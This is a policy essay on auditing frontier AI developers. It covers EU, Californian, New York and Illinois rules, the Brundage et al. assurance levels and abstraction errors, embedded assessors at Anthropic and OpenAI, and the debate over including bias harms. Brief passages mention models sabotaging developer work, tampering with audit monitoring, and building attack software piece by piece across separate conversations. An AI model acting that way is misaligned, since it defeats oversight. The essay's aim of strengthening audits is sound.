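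In the EU, the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the underlying legal duties whether or not they sign.

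| Rules | Who has the main duties | Outside check | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Not required | 72 hours |
| Illinois | The same developers as in California | Yearly audit of the company from 2028 | 72 hours |
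| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Tests of the model before release, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU code covers more than the state laws. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Hiring bias could therefore count as a systemic risk, but only on a very large scale.

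The code also calls for outside evaluation earlier than Illinois does. Independent evaluators normally test a model before release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. These evaluators test the model, while the Illinois auditor examines the company, so a developer that operates in both places will need both the evaluation and the audit. The Illinois act doesn't require the auditor to use the European results.

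California has started to organise the AI auditing profession without requiring audits of frontier developers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes laws signed in September that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to influence AI governance around the world.

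### Four risks and the whole company

In January 2026, before Illinois acted, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a much more demanding kind of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and also to judge their practices against outside standards. An auditor could then object to a weak framework as well as to a broken promise. The audit would cover four categories of risk:

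- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or sexual images of children
- unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every incident except those that did no great harm or didn't involve frontier systems, such as accidents with self-driving cars. They also compared the list with the California and New York laws, and found that the laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out the social risks. Illinois defines catastrophic risk very similarly, so its law probably has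 the same gaps.

Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. They also don't make discrimination a category of its own.

The audit covers the whole company, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an "abstraction error" and describe four forms of it. The examples in this section are invented.

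| Abstraction error | Example |
|---|---|
| The auditor examines the best-behaved system | The public chatbot is safe, but staff use a more powerful version with no filters. |
| The system changes after the audit | The developer gives the chatbot access to email a week after the auditor leaves. |
| Safe parts combine into an unsafe whole | The model refuses to plan a cyberattack but will write each piece of the software in separate conversations. |
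| The auditor checks the wrong boundary | The public service is secure, but a thief can copy the model from a research server. |

The first error is particularly relevant to internal use. A model the developer never releases won't appear in a test of its products, but it may have more permissions than any customer's version and be able to access the company's own code. To find such models, auditors would examine how the company divides its computing power. If a developer can account for only 80% of its chips, the rest might be running a model the auditors don't know about.

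Auditors would also look at governance, for example by interviewing staff about whether managers rush safety decisions to meet a release date. Process-oriented auditors do this in other audits too, but at a frontier developer it would also help them decide how far to trust the company's documents.

### Four levels of assurance

Checking everything is expensive, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

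| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; tests of one system through its ordinary interface, plus some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months; deeper access to important systems, internal records and interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
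| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks of the hardware, and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

At level 1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could also report that it had repeated the developer's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. A level 4 audit would be good enough to verify a treaty between rival countries such as the United States and China.

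Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. When they wrote, only level 1 was in use, and level 4 was not yet technically possible. In one of the first examples of level 1, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model might sabotage the company's work. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year would be a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue.

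The Illinois audit doesn't fit any one of these levels. It covers the company's practices more broadly than level 1, but the act doesn't guarantee level 1's tests or level 2's staff interviews. Two auditors could comply with it and provide very different assurance. The act's requirement to describe the method would at least help readers notice the difference.

Many of the proposal's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or would benefit from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, although the abstraction errors are plausible regardless of who points them out. The proposal also warns about conflicts of interest, and would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor at level 3 and above.

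### Findings that expire

A yearly audit can become outdated within days, since developers frequently change their models, filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If an auditor found a chatbot safe because it couldn't send email, that finding would expire on the day the developer connected the chatbot to an email account.

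How often an auditor checks something would depend on how quickly it changes. An auditor might examine a company's safety culture and responsibilities once or twice a year. A new model, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the system's settings and behavior for changes.

This approach is much like the change control plans for medical devices, but it would cover changes the developer had not planned. It could overwhelm readers if findings lapsed every time someone adjusted a filter, so auditors would need to decide in advance which changes matter. Illinois has no such rule, and its auditor reports once a year, so a developer could release a model in February and replace it in November before the next audit begins.

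### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. The evaluators' assessments were usually one-off, focused more on models than on companies, and depended on confidential contracts. Two leading developers have since let outsiders work much more closely with them.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

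In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in mid-November that it had agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive people; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each can examine only what its agreement covers. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

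| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may examine | Much of what an employee could see | What each agreement covers |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

Anthropic's arrangement seems better suited to finding unexpected problems, because METR can follow a problem from one team to another. Four specialist groups may together know more than one, but an assessor at OpenAI may find that the important evidence lies outside the agreed scope. Any resulting delay could matter a great deal if OpenAI released a model in the meantime and people began to rely on it.

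METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare their practices and recommend the better ones. Brundage and colleagues mention the risk that confidential information will leak between competitors who share an auditor. The analogy with bank examiners is also limited, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose to invite their assessors. The assessors also lack common criteria, so some of their work is closer to evaluation than to an audit.

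### Bills that would go further

A California bill, AB 1, would make embedded evaluation compulsory. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes it as one of the most consequential bills of the new session. The state would assign evaluators to large frontier developers, so a developer could no longer choose a lenient one. Developers would have to assess and address severe threats both before using a model internally and before releasing it. The state's emergency office could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

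The ASSURE Act would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its technical faults to need fixing. The advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI are co-sponsors, according to *ASSURE Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's page on the bill.

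A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety work, research and serving customers. An independent party would verify the figures. The reports would give California some of the computing records that Brundage and colleagues want for the higher levels of assurance.

Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would make frontier developers and large chatbot providers publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. It includes third-party audits of large frontier developers. If it passed in that form, auditors might have to examine how chatbots talk to children, which the existing act does not cover.

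Congress could stop much of this. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It had not been formally introduced when Newsweek reported on it. The Illinois act already allows developers to follow designated federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules include an equivalent independent audit. A federal law that overrode the act could remove that safeguard.

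More audits also require more auditors. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and setting up a body to audit them.

### The UK institute's narrower remit

Governments can also test models themselves. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make sexual images of children.

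The institute is not a regulator, and developers give it access voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the institute and its US counterpart have found safety problems that the developers then fixed. These tests come at a more useful time than a yearly audit, but the institute's remit gives its testers no particular reason to look for bias against women, even if a model had a clear one.

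Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. That decision is easier to defend if another public body with similar access to the models tests them for bias, but the ICO's audits of recruitment suppliers left out generative AI.

### Should these audits include present harms?

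Critics have argued for years that attention to catastrophic risk comes at the expense of people AI already harms. In a 2023 statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers criticised a call to pause AI development for dwelling on hypothetical dangers instead of the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. A *Nature* editorial that year, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made a similar case.

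Applied to audits, the criticism is that Illinois has highly qualified auditors examine the most powerful AI companies but tells them to ignore the harms they are most likely to find. The auditors will look for models that could kill more than 50 people, which may never exist, but not for models that underrate women's CVs.

Defenders of these audits answer that a rare disaster can still deserve most of an auditor's time. A court can compensate a woman who didn't get a job because of a biased model, but it can't undo an epidemic. Recent advances in AI have also made the dangers harder to dismiss as science fiction.

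They also argue that other laws deal with discrimination. The Illinois act leaves all other legal duties in place, so an employer that uses a biased model can still face a discrimination claim. Brundage and colleagues likewise see frontier audits as one layer of oversight, alongside checks in particular sectors.

This is truer of the law than of the checks. US bank regulators left generative AI out of their model guidance, federal agencies no longer have to compare error rates between groups, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. New York City employers can often avoid a bias audit.

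Cities may not be able to fill the gap. The Illinois act gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, which might prevent Chicago from requiring bias tests of those models. But California's law overrides only local rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city there could still adopt a hiring law like New York City's.

The other defence of a narrow scope is that different risks require different expertise. Someone who can judge whether a model would help to make a virus usually can't judge whether an employer's selection process is lawful, or vice versa. A single audit of everything might also do everything badly. Auditors of online platforms have to check dozens of obligations, and they tend to be strict about simple notices and lenient about serious risks. Similarly, a broad audit of an AI developer could leave a poor weapons test with too little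 scrutiny because the auditor spent the time on matters such as hiring.

The model's biases should still be examined, but by different auditors, because the work requires different expertise. If 400 employers build hiring tools on the same model, each employer's auditor sees only a small part of the problem, and perhaps none has enough applicants to measure it. A specialist working at the developer could test the model once and give all 400 auditors the result. Each auditor would still have to check the employer's own tool, because each employer uses different instructions and filters.

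Illinois could therefore keep its catastrophic-risk audit unchanged and separately require a bias test of any general-purpose model whose developer sells it for hiring, lending or similar decisions. That would revive the three-layer proposal's best idea, passing findings from the people who examine a model to the people who examine its uses.
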